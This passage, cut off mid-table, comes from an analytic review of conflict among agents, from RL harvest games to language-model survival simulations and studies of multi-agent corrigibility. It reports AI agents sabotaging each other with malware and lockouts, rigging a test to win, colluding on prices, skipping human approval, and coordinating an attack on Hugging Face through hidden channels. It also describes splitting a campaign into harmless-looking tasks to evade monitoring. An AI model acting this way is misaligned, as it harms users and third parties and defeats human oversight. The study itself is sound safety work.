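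This suggests that what Leibo and colleagues saw isn't limited to pairs of agents. The evidence is thin, because Zheng and colleagues only briefly describe a demonstration. They don't report how often the agents attacked, whether they attacked less when there was more food, or what the rewards for gathering were. They describe killing as a way to monopolise the food, which implies that food was the motive, but their platform lets users attach a reward to almost any event, including an attack.

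*Variational Policy Propagation for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a later MAgent scenario, "jungle", in which agents get a reward for eating food and a higher one for attacking other agents. The reward for attacking is a conflict instruction, so attacks in jungle, like those of Raviv's aggressive robots, don't count as unintended.

### Robots that evolved to hide their food

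Agents without a weapon can still compete. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009), robots searched an arena for a food source and could emit blue light, which other robots could see with their cameras. The researchers used artificial evolution instead of training and scored the robots on their success at finding food.

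Within a few generations, the robots were good at finding the food but still flashed their lights at random. As they gathered at the food, their lights made the area around it bright and revealed its position. The robots were competing for the food, so evolution soon favoured those that stayed dark near it. Discover's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* reports that after about 500 generations, around 60% of the robots never emitted light near food, though about 10% did so most of the time.

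According to Mitri and colleagues, the light never disappeared completely because a flash is a weaker clue to the location of food when robots flash less often near it. Flashing then does a robot little harm, so selection against it is weak, and random mutations keep some of the robots flashing. The robots also varied in their response to light. Discover reports that a third were strongly attracted to blue light and another third moved away from it.

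The robots' interests conflicted, but they did not fight. A robot that kept its light off made the food harder for others to find without stopping them from moving, seeing or eating. Calling this deception, as the headline does, is a bit like calling Braitenberg's vehicle aggressive. The robots' lights came on less often in one part of the arena, and the robots need not have known what the others would infer from that.

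How strongly robots compete also depends on how the experimenters select them. *Conditions for the Emergence of Communication* reports an earlier experiment in which Floreano compared selecting the best individual robots with selecting whole colonies, using both closely and distantly related robots. Under colony selection, a robot that keeps food from its companions can harm its own chances of being selected. A more recent article, *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, argues more generally that a swarm does better at its user's objective when each robot's interest is closer to the group's.

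### Language models in an orchard

Two papers from October 2026 update the harvest game. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the small trained networks with large language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol. In its version, OpenHarvest, five agents share an orchard with apples of several colours and stages of ripeness. The agents aren't told how much reward each kind gives or how fast it grows back, and have to work this out over five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map.

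The agents can also "zap" another agent, which sends it back to a starting point and freezes it for 12 steps. According to the prompt, no agent gains or loses points from a zap.

All eight models, each playing in a team of five copies, stripped the orchard before the end of the trial. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average of 13.5 points per agent, and kept its orchard going much longer than the others. GPT-6-Sol scored 10.2 and the rest scored between 8.3 and 9.3, close to the score of a simple program that eats apples as fast as it can. Claude's orchards lasted longest in the second trial, but even they ran out sooner in later trials, as its agents observed the others taking the apples they had left to regrow and one wrote that "saving apples for regrowth rarely pays".

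The payoffs still follow the pattern that Leibo and colleagues described. Guo and colleagues prompted some copies of GPT-6-Luna to act for the whole group and others to act only for their own score. In OpenHarvest, the selfish copies scored higher however many of their companions were cooperative, so agents had two reasons to defect: greed (exploiting cooperators) and fear (being exploited by defectors). Defecting here means following a selfish prompt, which could lead an agent to zap its rivals or just to eat too much.

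The agents attacked each other at least some of the time. In an example from a GPT-6-Sol team, one agent had set itself the goal of zapping a neighbour and marked it as done by step 10. By step 40, its record listed three occasions on which others had sent it back to a starting point. But Guo and colleagues don't report how often the models zapped overall, so the paper doesn't show whether this was typical or whether scarcity made it more common.

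The zaps evidently didn't protect the orchard as the beam had in Harvest. In a team of five different models, a Claude agent identified one rival as the main culprit and noted that "Zapping E once or twice did not stop it." That team used up its apples far sooner than a team of Claude agents did, and Claude's score fell to the level of the others. The difference in playing time may partly explain why the zaps failed. The agents that Perolat and colleagues trained had played about 1.5 million steps before fighting broke out, while the language models had 2,000 steps in all. A language model can reason about the problem from the first step, but it doesn't get the thousands of attempts in which Perolat's agents learned to defend a patch.

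The companion game, OpenCleanup, is based on Cleanup, the river-cleaning game that Gallego also used. In OpenCleanup, a single Claude agent in a mixed team could keep apples growing by cleaning the river while the others ate, but doing so greatly lowered its own score. A single agent has no equivalent way to make four others leave apples on a tree.

### Paying agents for a good reputation

The other paper, Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, returns to small networks and deep Q-learning but changes the reward. Ten agents play Harvest and form opinions of those they can see. An agent loses standing if it eats one of the last two apples in view, if there are no apples around it at all, or if it fires at an agent in good standing. It gains standing by leaving one of the last two apples alone. Firing at an agent with a bad reputation has no effect on the shooter's standing. The reward at each step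 is then

$$\text{apples collected} + \text{reputation},$$

where reputation runs from −1 to 1. In some versions the agents also average their opinions with those of their neighbours or of the whole group, which is the gossip of the title.

Without reputation, the agents' average harvest peaked at 67 apples per game and then fell to about 50 as they learned to strip the orchard. With reputation, the average was above 110 in every version, and the agents spent less time out of the game. When agents shared their opinions with everyone, the harvest was largest but less evenly divided, perhaps because an agent with a bad reputation became a target for all the others and couldn't recover.

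Changing the reward thus reduced the fighting, as one would expect if the old reward had been sustaining it. But this isn't a clean test, because Wu's reward penalises stripping the orchard as well as unprovoked attacks, so the agents may have fought less simply because they had more apples. The agents were also rewarded mainly for their reputation, which can add up to 1,000 points over 1,000 steps, compared with about 110 from apples. And Wu assumes that gossip is always truthful, though an agent could gain by spreading lies about a competitor.

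Perolat's agents recovered from the collapse by fighting, but the harvest of Wu's agents without reputation stayed low, although they had beams and trained for 10,000 games. There are many possible reasons, since the number of agents, the networks and other details differed. Wu's result is still a reason not to assume that the third phase of Harvest always happens.

### Does supplying a beam invite its use?

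The beam in Gathering serves only to remove a rival. A sceptic could say that the researchers wrote the fight into the game by giving the agents a weapon, so it is hardly surprising that the agents used it. Training also guarantees that they try it, because an agent that picks among eight actions at random fires on about one step in eight.

Having a beam does not by itself explain why the agents attacked. They had the same beam in every version of Gathering but used it much more in some than in others. In Harvest, they learned not to use it while apples were plentiful and began using it again only after the apple supply had collapsed.

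The effect of removal time is stronger evidence that the agents learned to attack than the effect of scarcity. Leibo and colleagues counted shots whether or not they hit anything, and an agent loses nothing by firing at a wall while it waits for an apple to reappear, so some of the extra shooting under scarcity could come from idle agents. But idle agents would have no reason to fire more when removal lasts longer, because the length of removal makes no difference to a shot that misses.

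The payoffs determined how much fighting there was, but the objection is right that the beam made it possible, and that matters to anyone designing a swarm. Mitri's robots had lights and cameras, so they competed by hiding. A delivery robot has no beam, but it can park across a doorway, and Leibo and colleagues mention blocking a rival's path as another form defection could take. Gathering and Harvest don't test whether agents would learn to misuse an ordinary action like that.

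The sceptic has a better case with language models. Guo and colleagues' prompt describes the zap and lists it among the modes and goals that an agent may choose, which suggests attacking much more directly than giving an agent an action it has never tried. Answering the objection for language models would require varying the supply of apples and counting the zaps. The stakes in OpenHarvest are also low, since a zapped agent loses only time, whereas language-model agents in survival simulations can die.

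## Language-model agents that fight without being told to

The agents in OpenHarvest could at worst freeze each other for a few steps. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) built a world in which language-model agents could kill each other. They based it on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for food.

The world is a grid of 30 by 30 squares, and every agent has a store of energy. Moving uses 2 units, staying put uses 1, and stepping onto food adds 50. An agent that runs out dies. Agents can also send messages, give energy to a neighbour, use 150 units to reproduce, or attack a neighbour to take its energy. The prompt includes these rules but no goal, so nobody told the agents to survive, compete or attack.

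In a simulation with up to 60 agents and 1,000 steps, GPT-4o's agents shared a lot of energy and occasionally attacked. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agents also attacked, mostly when they were sharing less.

The highest attack rates come from a much smaller test. Masumori and Ikegami put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each, on a grid where food never appeared. An agent that took its neighbour's energy could roughly double its remaining time but would still starve. They ran the test with the usual prompt and again with one extra sentence, "You are a player in a simulation game."

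| Model | Attacked, usual prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared energy, usual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only GPT-4o had an attack rate above 80%, though Masumori and Ikegami attribute such rates to "the strongest models". GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were newer and generally more capable, never attacked. All eight models are now more than a year old, so their attack rates are weak evidence of how current models behave.

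The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, and the published averages and standard deviations also fit six trials per model and prompt. GPT-4o therefore seems to have attacked in five of six trials with the usual prompt and one of six with the extra sentence. If the extra sentence made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 8% of the time.

Most of these attacks probably weren't combat in the sense used here, because a dead agent can't respond. But one agent gave the other's earlier attack as a reason for its own, so at least some of the violence was mutual.

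### Instinct, option or role?

Masumori and Ikegami call their results evidence of "genuine survival instincts". The prompt is a simpler explanation, though only a partial one. Agents were told that they could "attack and kill" others to get their energy, and the form that they filled in at every step had a line for naming a victim. They clearly needed this option in order to attack, but five of the eight models had it and never used it in the two-agent test. The word "kill" doesn't seem to have mattered much, since Masumori and Ikegami found similar behaviour in preliminary tests with milder wording.

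Training data may explain more. Masumori and Ikegami think the models picked up survival reasoning from the many examples in human writing. They may well be right, but that makes "instinct" a doubtful word, because someone continuing a story about two starving strangers will sometimes write a killing without being hungry. One agent's message to its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack", sounds like film dialogue.

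The prompt also encourages role-play by asking each agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings". GPT-4o attacked less under the "game" prompt. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign that its aggression was serious, since it mostly stopped attacking once it believed nothing was at stake. Role-play could explain the result at least as well. A world in which food is worth 50 points already looks like a game, so the extra sentence may have changed the role GPT-4o was playing more than its beliefs about the stakes.

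Another experiment by Masumori and Ikegami is a better test of the instinct explanation. They told agents to fetch treasure and, in one version, put a poison zone in the way and warned them that entering it was deadly. If a drive to survive caused the killings, the models that killed should also have avoided the poison. GPT-4o fits this prediction, because it obeyed the order to fetch the treasure in only a third of its trials. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which attacked its neighbour in half of its trials, walked into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to enter, yet in the two-agent test it never attacked and usually gave energy away, which shortened its own life.

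This doesn't rule out the explanation altogether, because an explicit order to fetch treasure might have outweighed Gemini's instinct. A useful follow-up would repeat the two-agent test with an attack that kills the neighbour but yields no energy. An agent attacking to survive should then stop, whereas one playing a desperate character might continue.

### Four agents and one battery

A second survival study has no attack action. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) gave four copies of a model the "primary goal" of surviving for 13 turns. Each turn uses one unit of power, and they calculated that an agent needs 12.5 units to survive. In the hardest version, each agent starts with 10 units and a shared battery holds another 10. If each agent draws 2.5 units, they all survive. But an agent can draw 5 at once, so two agents can empty the battery and leave the other two to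 shut down.

There is also a forbidden power grid, which provides 10 units at a time. The prompt includes a warning that the grid supplies hospitals and homes and that using it harms people.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's agents almost never used the grid, and only 45% of them survived the hardest version. Mohammadi and Yavari's totals imply that these agents emptied the battery, so they took enough power to save all four but divided it badly. This interference was fatal, although no agent acted directly on another. The agents could also have given each other power, but hardly any model's agents did.

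Gemini 2.0 Flash's agents all survived, but they tapped the grid an average of 36 times per run, when four taps, one per agent, would have been enough. In the easiest version, where they started with 30 units and needed no more, they still tapped it about 25 times. They tapped more when power was scarce, but need can't explain most of what they took. On turn 5 of one run, a Gemini agent described its 16 units as "dangerously low", although they would have lasted to the end with some to spare. Either it miscalculated or it was writing as a desperate character would.

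Mohammadi and Yavari then tried giving the agents simulated emotions. In one test, an agent that had tapped the grid received a first-person message about feeling strong guilt. This alone cut the average for Gemini 2.0 Flash in the hardest version from 36 taps to about 9, without changing how much power the agents needed or what the grid offered. Role-play predicts this drop, because the message gives the model a remorseful character to play. A survival instinct doesn't, but it could still be compatible with the drop, since the agents had been taking far more power than they needed and could take less and still have enough.

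### Selfish hunters

In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave each agent a character. Eight agents, all running on GPT-5-mini in the main experiments, live in a text-only world of hunter-gatherers where they can collect plants, hunt, have children, share health points, rob and fight. Two care only about themselves, two about their families, two about anyone who would help them in return, and two about everybody.

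In a run with scarce food, one of the two selfish agents attacked the other on step 2 and kept attacking it. In its reasoning, it called the victim "same type, most dangerous". The victim never hit back and spent its turns trying to arrange joint hunts. A family-minded agent killed the weakened victim on step 10, and two agents together killed the original attacker on step 15.

By the rules in the attacker's prompt, a successful robbery would have moved 3 health points from the victim to the robber, while a successful fight took 6 from the victim and gave the attacker nothing. Attempting either action used up 1 of the agent's own points. The attacker therefore accepted a loss to remove a competitor for food, as the trained agents in Gathering learned to do when apples were scarce.

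Nobody told the selfish agent to attack its own type, but its prompt describes it as willing to "fight if necessary", so only its choice of victim was unprompted. The prompt also includes a form for every agent's memories, with a section for planning retaliation that suggests "fight him to death" as one possible goal. An agent that proposed on the first step to eliminate both selfish agents had read all this too, so its plan was less spontaneous than Zhou and colleagues suggest.

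Zhou and colleagues think such attacks help explain why selfish agents do so badly, although they also call the killings rare. Their survival counts don't support this explanation. Selfish agents survived to the end in one of the four runs with scarce food and two of the eight with plentiful food, a quarter in both cases. The story of the two selfish agents shows that such an attack can happen, but not that attacks happen often enough to determine who survives.

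### Three copies of Claude and one program

The agents in these three studies knew they had to survive, or at least that they could die. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents fought over ordinary office work. The company based the experiment on behavior it had seen from agents in real use.

Anthropic's researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine, which all three could reach, ran a Python program, and the researchers asked each copy to rewrite it in a different language. In one run, the languages were Rust, Go and TypeScript. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. The researchers repeated the experiment 120 times with each model and watched each group for four hours.

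The program could end up in only one language, so each agent's progress undid another's. Every model Anthropic tested soon treated the other agents' interference as deliberate. The agents shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of the machine and planted malicious software.

This was combat in the full sense, because the attacks were mutual and repeated, and an agent without access can't do its job. It is also a much better example of unrequested fighting than the Sugarscape study, since the task was to rewrite a program and didn't come with a list of attacks. The agents did have administrator rights, which allowed them to install software and also to remove each other's access. One Mythos Preview agent considered cutting off the others' access and noted that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues".

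Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

| Ending | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent shut the others out |
| Passivity | All the agents but one gave up |
| Truce | All three agreed to end the conflict, by standing down or in some other way |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going on after four hours |

Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours. About 118 of the 120 Mythos 5 runs (98%) ended in a truce. In many of the successful runs, the agents worked out that they had conflicting instructions, apologised, removed their malicious software and asked for a human to step in.

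The 98% describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with the Mythos models, one agent won by force and then restored the others' access. Anthropic says that these models often locked the others out before settling anything. A model that is better at the work is also quicker at winning a fight, and Anthropic concludes that a more capable model isn't necessarily more peaceful.

A truce can leave the users dissatisfied too. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to see which version of the program performed best. The Rust agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win, and Rust won. The other two agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' tasks. This was clearly better than another two hours of sabotage, but nobody had authorised the agents to settle the conflict this way.

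### What the three impossible tasks prove

The experiment shows that language-model agents can start fighting even when no one tells them to, the prompt offers no attack option, and nothing threatens their survival. Three harmless tasks that can't all succeed are enough if the agents can stop each other. Someone who checked each task separately would find nothing wrong.

The experiment doesn't prove that the models are aggressive by nature. Anthropic reports no comparison with compatible tasks, where the three agents might have ignored or helped each other. The results also don't show how often such fights happen in real use, which depends on how often people give agents incompatible jobs on the same machine. All the models were Claude models, and each group consisted of three copies of one model. A mixed group might find it harder to agree on a truce.

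Wikipedia's Cydebot and RussBot also had incompatible instructions, but because they could only edit pages, they just obstructed each other. The Claude agents could also take away each other's access, and the same kind of conflict turned into combat. However, the two bots could never have noticed that their instructions conflicted and called a truce.

Specification gaming is harder to rule out. The agents were not scored during the four hours, but their earlier training may have favoured finishing a task whatever gets in the way. Anthropic suspects that the models that escalated most were unable to consider what the other agents wanted, and that training a model to work unsupervised may make it less inclined to stop and ask. The second effect would be a form of goal misgeneralisation if persistence was the right habit in training, where obstacles were never other agents with their own tasks.

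*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in a simulated business competition called Vending Bench Arena. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to business-specific training and to training meant to protect Claude against hostile agents. It left both out when training Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared. This is good evidence that the training had caused it, though the competition itself gave the agents a reason to work against each other.

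### 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs

Language-model agents can also ruin each other's work without paying attention to each other. In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no way to coordinate, the agents began sending automatic requests 30 times a second to get their own jobs accepted. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

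This is a social dilemma like those in the orchard games. An agent that asks more often improves its own chances, but when all the agents do it, they jam the system. This was mutual obstruction rather than combat, because the requests weren't aimed at anyone and every agent could keep sending them. We can't tell how much work was lost without knowing how many jobs the system would have accepted from agents that asked less often.

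Anthropic blames the scale of such failures on how alike the agents are. Copies of one model in the same situation tend to make the same choice, so a bad choice is seldom limited to one agent. In an early version of another experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave the same name to their part of a shared project. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time.

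Agents with opposed interests can also cooperate too much. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers with identical costs. When given a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's public prices to the penny. Some of these agents wrote that a price war would hurt them all, unlike the two programs selling *The Making of a Fly*, which pushed their prices up by accident.

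### The attack on Hugging Face

A group of OpenAI's agents also worked together, without being asked to, to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Anderson, OpenAI researchers revealed at a security conference in August 2026 that the agents had coordinated the attack through channels nobody meant them to use.

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and each was supposed to work independently. Instead, they communicated through a hidden message board, and some began to call the group a "swarm".

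The agents were on the same side and did not fight each other. The test setup also gave them some encouragement. Anderson notes that OpenAI had used models with a reduced tendency to refuse hacking requests and had deliberately switched off its monitoring for these tests. As with Zhou's selfish hunters, the rules presumably allowed hostile acts of some kind, but nobody had asked the agents to attack this particular target.

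Anderson says the agents were trying to get the answers to their test, but wrote this while outside investigations were still under way and many details were unclear. If Anderson is right, the agents were pursuing a high score instead of the skill the test was meant to measure.

That looks a lot like specification gaming by a group. But taking a test doesn't usually change a model, so any selection by score would have to come from training. Earlier training may well have rewarded agents for finding shortcuts to a good score, and Anderson says that at least some OpenAI models still in training interacted with the group. Neither point shows that attacking Hugging Face raised any agent's score.

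Training may also explain why so many agents joined in. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that an important cause was training agents to work as subagents, which take their tasks from a coordinating agent. Subagents are right to defer to the coordinator, but on an unauthorised message board the same habit would lead an agent to help with whatever the others had started. That would be goal misgeneralisation, and it could occur alongside specification gaming if one agent attacked to get the answers and others followed its lead.

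The agents' recorded reasoning partly supports this. One agent justified continuing the attack by writing "peers doing it", and others used tools that other agents had shared. OpenAI once cleared the message board without realizing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again.

However, Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The attackers may therefore have been inclined to attack even without the board. The incident supports Anderson's broader claim, that safety doesn't carry over from single agents to groups, much more strongly if the board changed what the agents did than if it merely brought the worst of them together.

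## Why agents that pass alone can fail together, and what prevents it

Anderson's broader claim is that agents can fail as a group even when each does as specified. The Hugging Face attack supports this, but an example with only two agents and a door is enough to show it.

### Two agents and one door

Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, write $\mathcal{F}^*$ for what the designers want from the group and $\hat{\mathcal{F}}_i$ for the specification they give to agent $i$. The specification that the group ends up with is

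$$\hat{\mathcal{F}} = \hat{\mathcal{F}}_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \hat{\mathcal{F}}_N,$$

where $\wedge$ means "and", so the group passes if every agent passes. The trouble is that $\hat{\mathcal{F}}$ is usually not equivalent to $\mathcal{F}^*$. Altmann and colleagues use the word "emergence" more narrowly than usual, for cases in which a group satisfies $\hat{\mathcal{F}}$ and violates $\mathcal{F}^*$.

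In one example, two agents start in separate rooms joined by a door that only one agent can pass through at a time. Each agent's target is in the other room. An agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching its target, so it takes the shortest path. Both agents start equally far from the door, so they reach it at the same moment and block each other until the run ends after 30 steps.

Suppose we write each agent's specification as two rules: never leave the shortest path, and never enter an occupied square.

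| Agents in the building | Agent 1 keeps its rules | Agent 2 keeps its rules | Everyone reaches their target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 only | yes | – | yes |
| Agent 2 only | – | yes | yes |
| Both, reaching the door at different times | yes | yes | yes |
| Both, reaching the door together | yes | yes | no |

In the last row, neither agent breaks a rule, so checking each agent more carefully against its own specification wouldn't reveal the problem. Training the agents to follow their specifications more closely wouldn't help either, because it can't restore what the designers lost when they divided the group's goal into individual ones.

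The gap can also waste effort without stopping the work. In a second game, two agents collect coins. One sometimes heads for a coin that the other is closer to, arrives too late, and then follows the other around without collecting anything. Altmann and colleagues saw this in 15 of 20 random layouts.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Engineers have a way of writing down what a proof about one component depends on:

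$$\langle A \rangle \; M \; \langle G \rangle.$$

This means component $M$ guarantees $G$ as long as its surroundings satisfy the assumption $A$. For the parcel robot in the earlier example, $A$ could be that every object in its way slides at less than 9.95 newtons, and $G$ that the robot never pushes harder than that. The guarantee holds because the sixth push, at 9.95 newtons, moves any such object.

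To combine two robots, the designer has to show that each robot's guarantee implies the other's assumption. That fails here because the proof about robot A assumes that objects slide out of the way, while robot B guarantees only that it won't push too hard. Writing the assumption down would have exposed the fault before anyone added a second robot.

Even when the guarantees do match, they can be circular. If each of two robots guarantees only that it will eventually move if the other does, both guarantees hold even when neither robot ever moves. Circular reasoning is safer for guarantees that something bad never happens. If both robots start out safe, and each behaves safely at every tick provided that the other has done so up to the previous tick, then neither can be the first to do harm.

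Assumptions about other agents are often hard to state. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Britain's Highway Code, under which drivers should not pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. Whether a car obeys depends partly on what the other driver does, so its designer has to assume something about other drivers, and the car may be unsafe whenever one of them behaves differently. Waymo's horn feature, which worked on streets but failed in a car park full of Waymos, relied on this kind of assumption.

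### What proofs about behaviour trees cover

The main theorem in Ögren and Sprague's review gives conditions under which a behaviour tree will finish its job. They divide the possible states of the world into $N$ operating regions, one for the states in which each leaf is in control. If the designer can number the regions so that the robot only ever moves to a higher-numbered region or to success, and the robot never stays in a region longer than a time $\tau$, then it succeeds within $N\tau$.

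Both conflicts between the parcel robots violate these conditions. A robot clearing boxes of at most 9 newtons stops pushing within six ticks, but a robot facing another robot never leaves the region in which it pushes. In the tug-of-war over the parcel, each robot keeps switching from "carrying a parcel" back to "looking for one".

Ögren and Sprague also give a result that allows for setbacks. If each move goes the right way with probability at least $p$, the expected number of moves before success is at most

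$$\frac{N}{p^N}.$$

With four regions, the limit is about 6 moves if one move in ten goes wrong and 64 if half do. Ögren and Sprague point out that the result also holds when an agent outside the model moves things around, provided it interferes only a finite number of times. If a rival takes the parcel back at every opportunity, $p$ is zero and there is no limit.

Software can check some properties automatically. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that translates a tree into the input of a model checker, a program that searches every state a system can reach for one that breaks a requirement. The user writes the requirements in temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually". For the parcel robot, two requirements could be "the push force is always below 10 newtons" and "a parcel on the tray eventually reaches the depot". *Verifying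 Safety of Behaviour Trees in Event-B* (2022) presents a method for proving that an existing tree never violates a given condition.

Whether the checker finds the seventh push depends on how the user describes the robot's surroundings. If the description lets objects resist with however much force, the checker will find it, even though the description doesn't mention a second robot. But if the description lets anything happen, every parcel can disappear, and no tree will pass the delivery requirement. The user therefore has to rule out some behaviour to prove anything useful, and the other robot may then do what the user ruled out.

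An alternative is to watch the robot while it works. *Formalizing the Execution Context of Behavior Trees for Runtime Verification* (2021) describes how to turn requirements into monitors that check the messages between a robot's software components. A monitor doesn't need a complete model of the surroundings, but it can report a fight only after the fight has begun. Unless somebody sets a deadline, it also can't distinguish a late parcel from one that will never arrive.

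### Corrigible agents and an incorrigible group

If the specification is wrong, people may count on being able to step in. An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction, including being switched off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group of agents may not be corrigible even if every member is corrigible when tested alone.

They start from an existing model of a single agent, which can act, ask a human for approval or switch itself off. It doesn't know how much the human will value the action. Asking is useful because the human can block a harmful action, but the human sometimes makes mistakes. If the agent expects a value of $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\beta$ measures how error-prone the human is, the agent prefers to ask exactly when

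$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

An agent that is confident enough in its own judgement no longer sees any point in asking.

In Agrawal and colleagues' example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. With $\sigma$ and $\beta$ both equal to 1, the limit is 0.5, so either agent alone would ask. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60 and the payoff is $0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2$. Here is what each agent expects, with the first agent's figure first:

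| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 asks** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps its campaign** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Suppose both agents ask the manager for permission to launch their campaigns. Agent 1 can raise its expected value from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching without permission, because this stops the manager from running only agent 2's campaign, which agent 1 thinks will lose money. Once agent 1 has done this, agent 2 also does better by launching without permission (0.10 instead of 0.03). Both agents then have a lower expected value than when they both asked.

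Whether this happens depends on what an agent's action adds to the result once the other has acted. For agent 1, that is

$$z = (0.4u_1 + 0.6u_2) - u_2 = 0.4\,(u_1 - u_2).$$

Agent 1 expects $z$ to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32. The single-agent formula gives a limit of 0.16, so the agent launches. If the payoffs added up, $z$ would be $u_1$, as if the other agent weren't there. Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigibility carries over to the group in that case. Two robots cleaning separate buildings might come close to it, unlike two robots in one corridor.

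The example doesn't depend on 0.48 being so close to the limit of 0.5. By the same formula, launching is each agent's best reply to the other's launch whenever they hold opposite opinions of any strength above 0.3. Agrawal and colleagues call such failures "the norm", but their published examples don't establish that. Their model has two agents that choose at the same time, can't communicate and know each other's beliefs, and they haven't tested it on real systems. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) had earlier studied simpler cases in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, including one in which an agent has to defend itself against an adversary and still remain willing to ask.

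### Recognising other agents and restricting actions

The parcel robots pushed each other because their sensors couldn't tell a robot from a box. *Rage Amongst the Machines* (Zuluaga, 2005) shows that recognising another robot can be harder in the real world than in simulation. Zuluaga could make the simulated robots out of reflective material, so that a single value from the laser scanner was enough to recognise one. Real reflective tape works only when the laser hits it almost head-on, and it would have blocked the scanner of the robot wearing it.

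Zuluaga instead wrote software that looked for objects about 30 cm wide standing clear of the walls. It was very reliable at finding robots, but it would also have classified a person's legs as two robots. This mistake is harmless if the robot responds by backing away, but it would be dangerous under a rule that only robots may be pushed, because the robot could then push a person.

Removing or weakening a harmful action, as the 8-newton limit on pushing does, doesn't require recognition. But the action may have been useful, as the beam in Harvest was for protecting the orchard.

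A list of forbidden actions also fails when agents can combine permitted actions to cause harm. According to Anderson, a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had Claude divide a cyber espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and pass them to other Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to detect the campaign when it was split up this way. Unlike in the blocked door example, the mismatch between the harmless-looking tasks and the harmful campaign was deliberate.

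### Who goes first

As the parcel robots' deadlock showed, a right-of-way rule needs some difference between the robots, such as their number, their load or the side from which they approach. Such rules need little computation and no communication, but they can fail when the robots don't differ in the way the rule requires. For example, if every robot at a crossroads gives way to the one on its right, the rule works for two or three robots, but when four arrive at once, each has a robot on its right and none of them moves.

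Two robots that block each other can use chance to decide which one backs up. Zuluaga notes that many animals settle disputes by waiting until one gives up, and that these disputes vary in length but are mostly short. Suppose two robots each draw a random waiting time from an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 seconds, and the one whose time runs out first backs up. They will block each other for 5 seconds on average, and for more than 15 seconds about one time in twenty.

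Altmann and colleagues changed their two-room map so that the two agents would behave differently. For agents that plan their route, they changed the weights on squares so that one agent's best route became a detour, which gave the other time to get through the door. The agents then needed 16.8 steps on average to reach both targets. For trained agents, they added an extra square for one agent to visit first, and the average was 13 steps. Both results are good compared with never arriving, but each fix suits one particular map, and the training for this task worked in only six of ten attempts.

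### Settling it by a show of aggression

Richard Vaughan and colleagues deliberately programmed robots that met in a narrow passage to hold a contest, modelled on the threat displays animals use to avoid physical combat. They tried setting each robot's aggression at random, by a fixed ranking, and by how much free space it could see. All three methods worked better than no contest, and none worked better than the others. Vaughan's student Zuluaga looked for a better way to choose the winner.

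In the contest, each robot calculates the minimum distance it will keep from the other, between 45 and 245 cm. A more aggressive robot has a shorter minimum. Both robots back away until the gap reaches one robot's minimum, and that robot then starts to drive forward. If one robot's minimum is 60 cm and the other's is 150 cm, the first advances once they are 60 cm apart, while the second keeps retreating until there is room to pass. The robots are explicitly programmed for conflict, but they aren't supposed to touch.

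Zuluaga proposed that the robot with more to lose should win. In one version, a robot's aggression grows with the time since it last reached a goal, and in a later version, with the time it has spent in the narrow part of the passage. If one robot is 8 metres into a 10-metre corridor and the other is 2 metres in, the second should back out because it has less distance to reverse.

Six simulated robots carried goods between two rooms, and Zuluaga counted their trips. The averages per run were:

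| Building and computer | No contest | Random aggression | Time since last goal | Time in narrow part |
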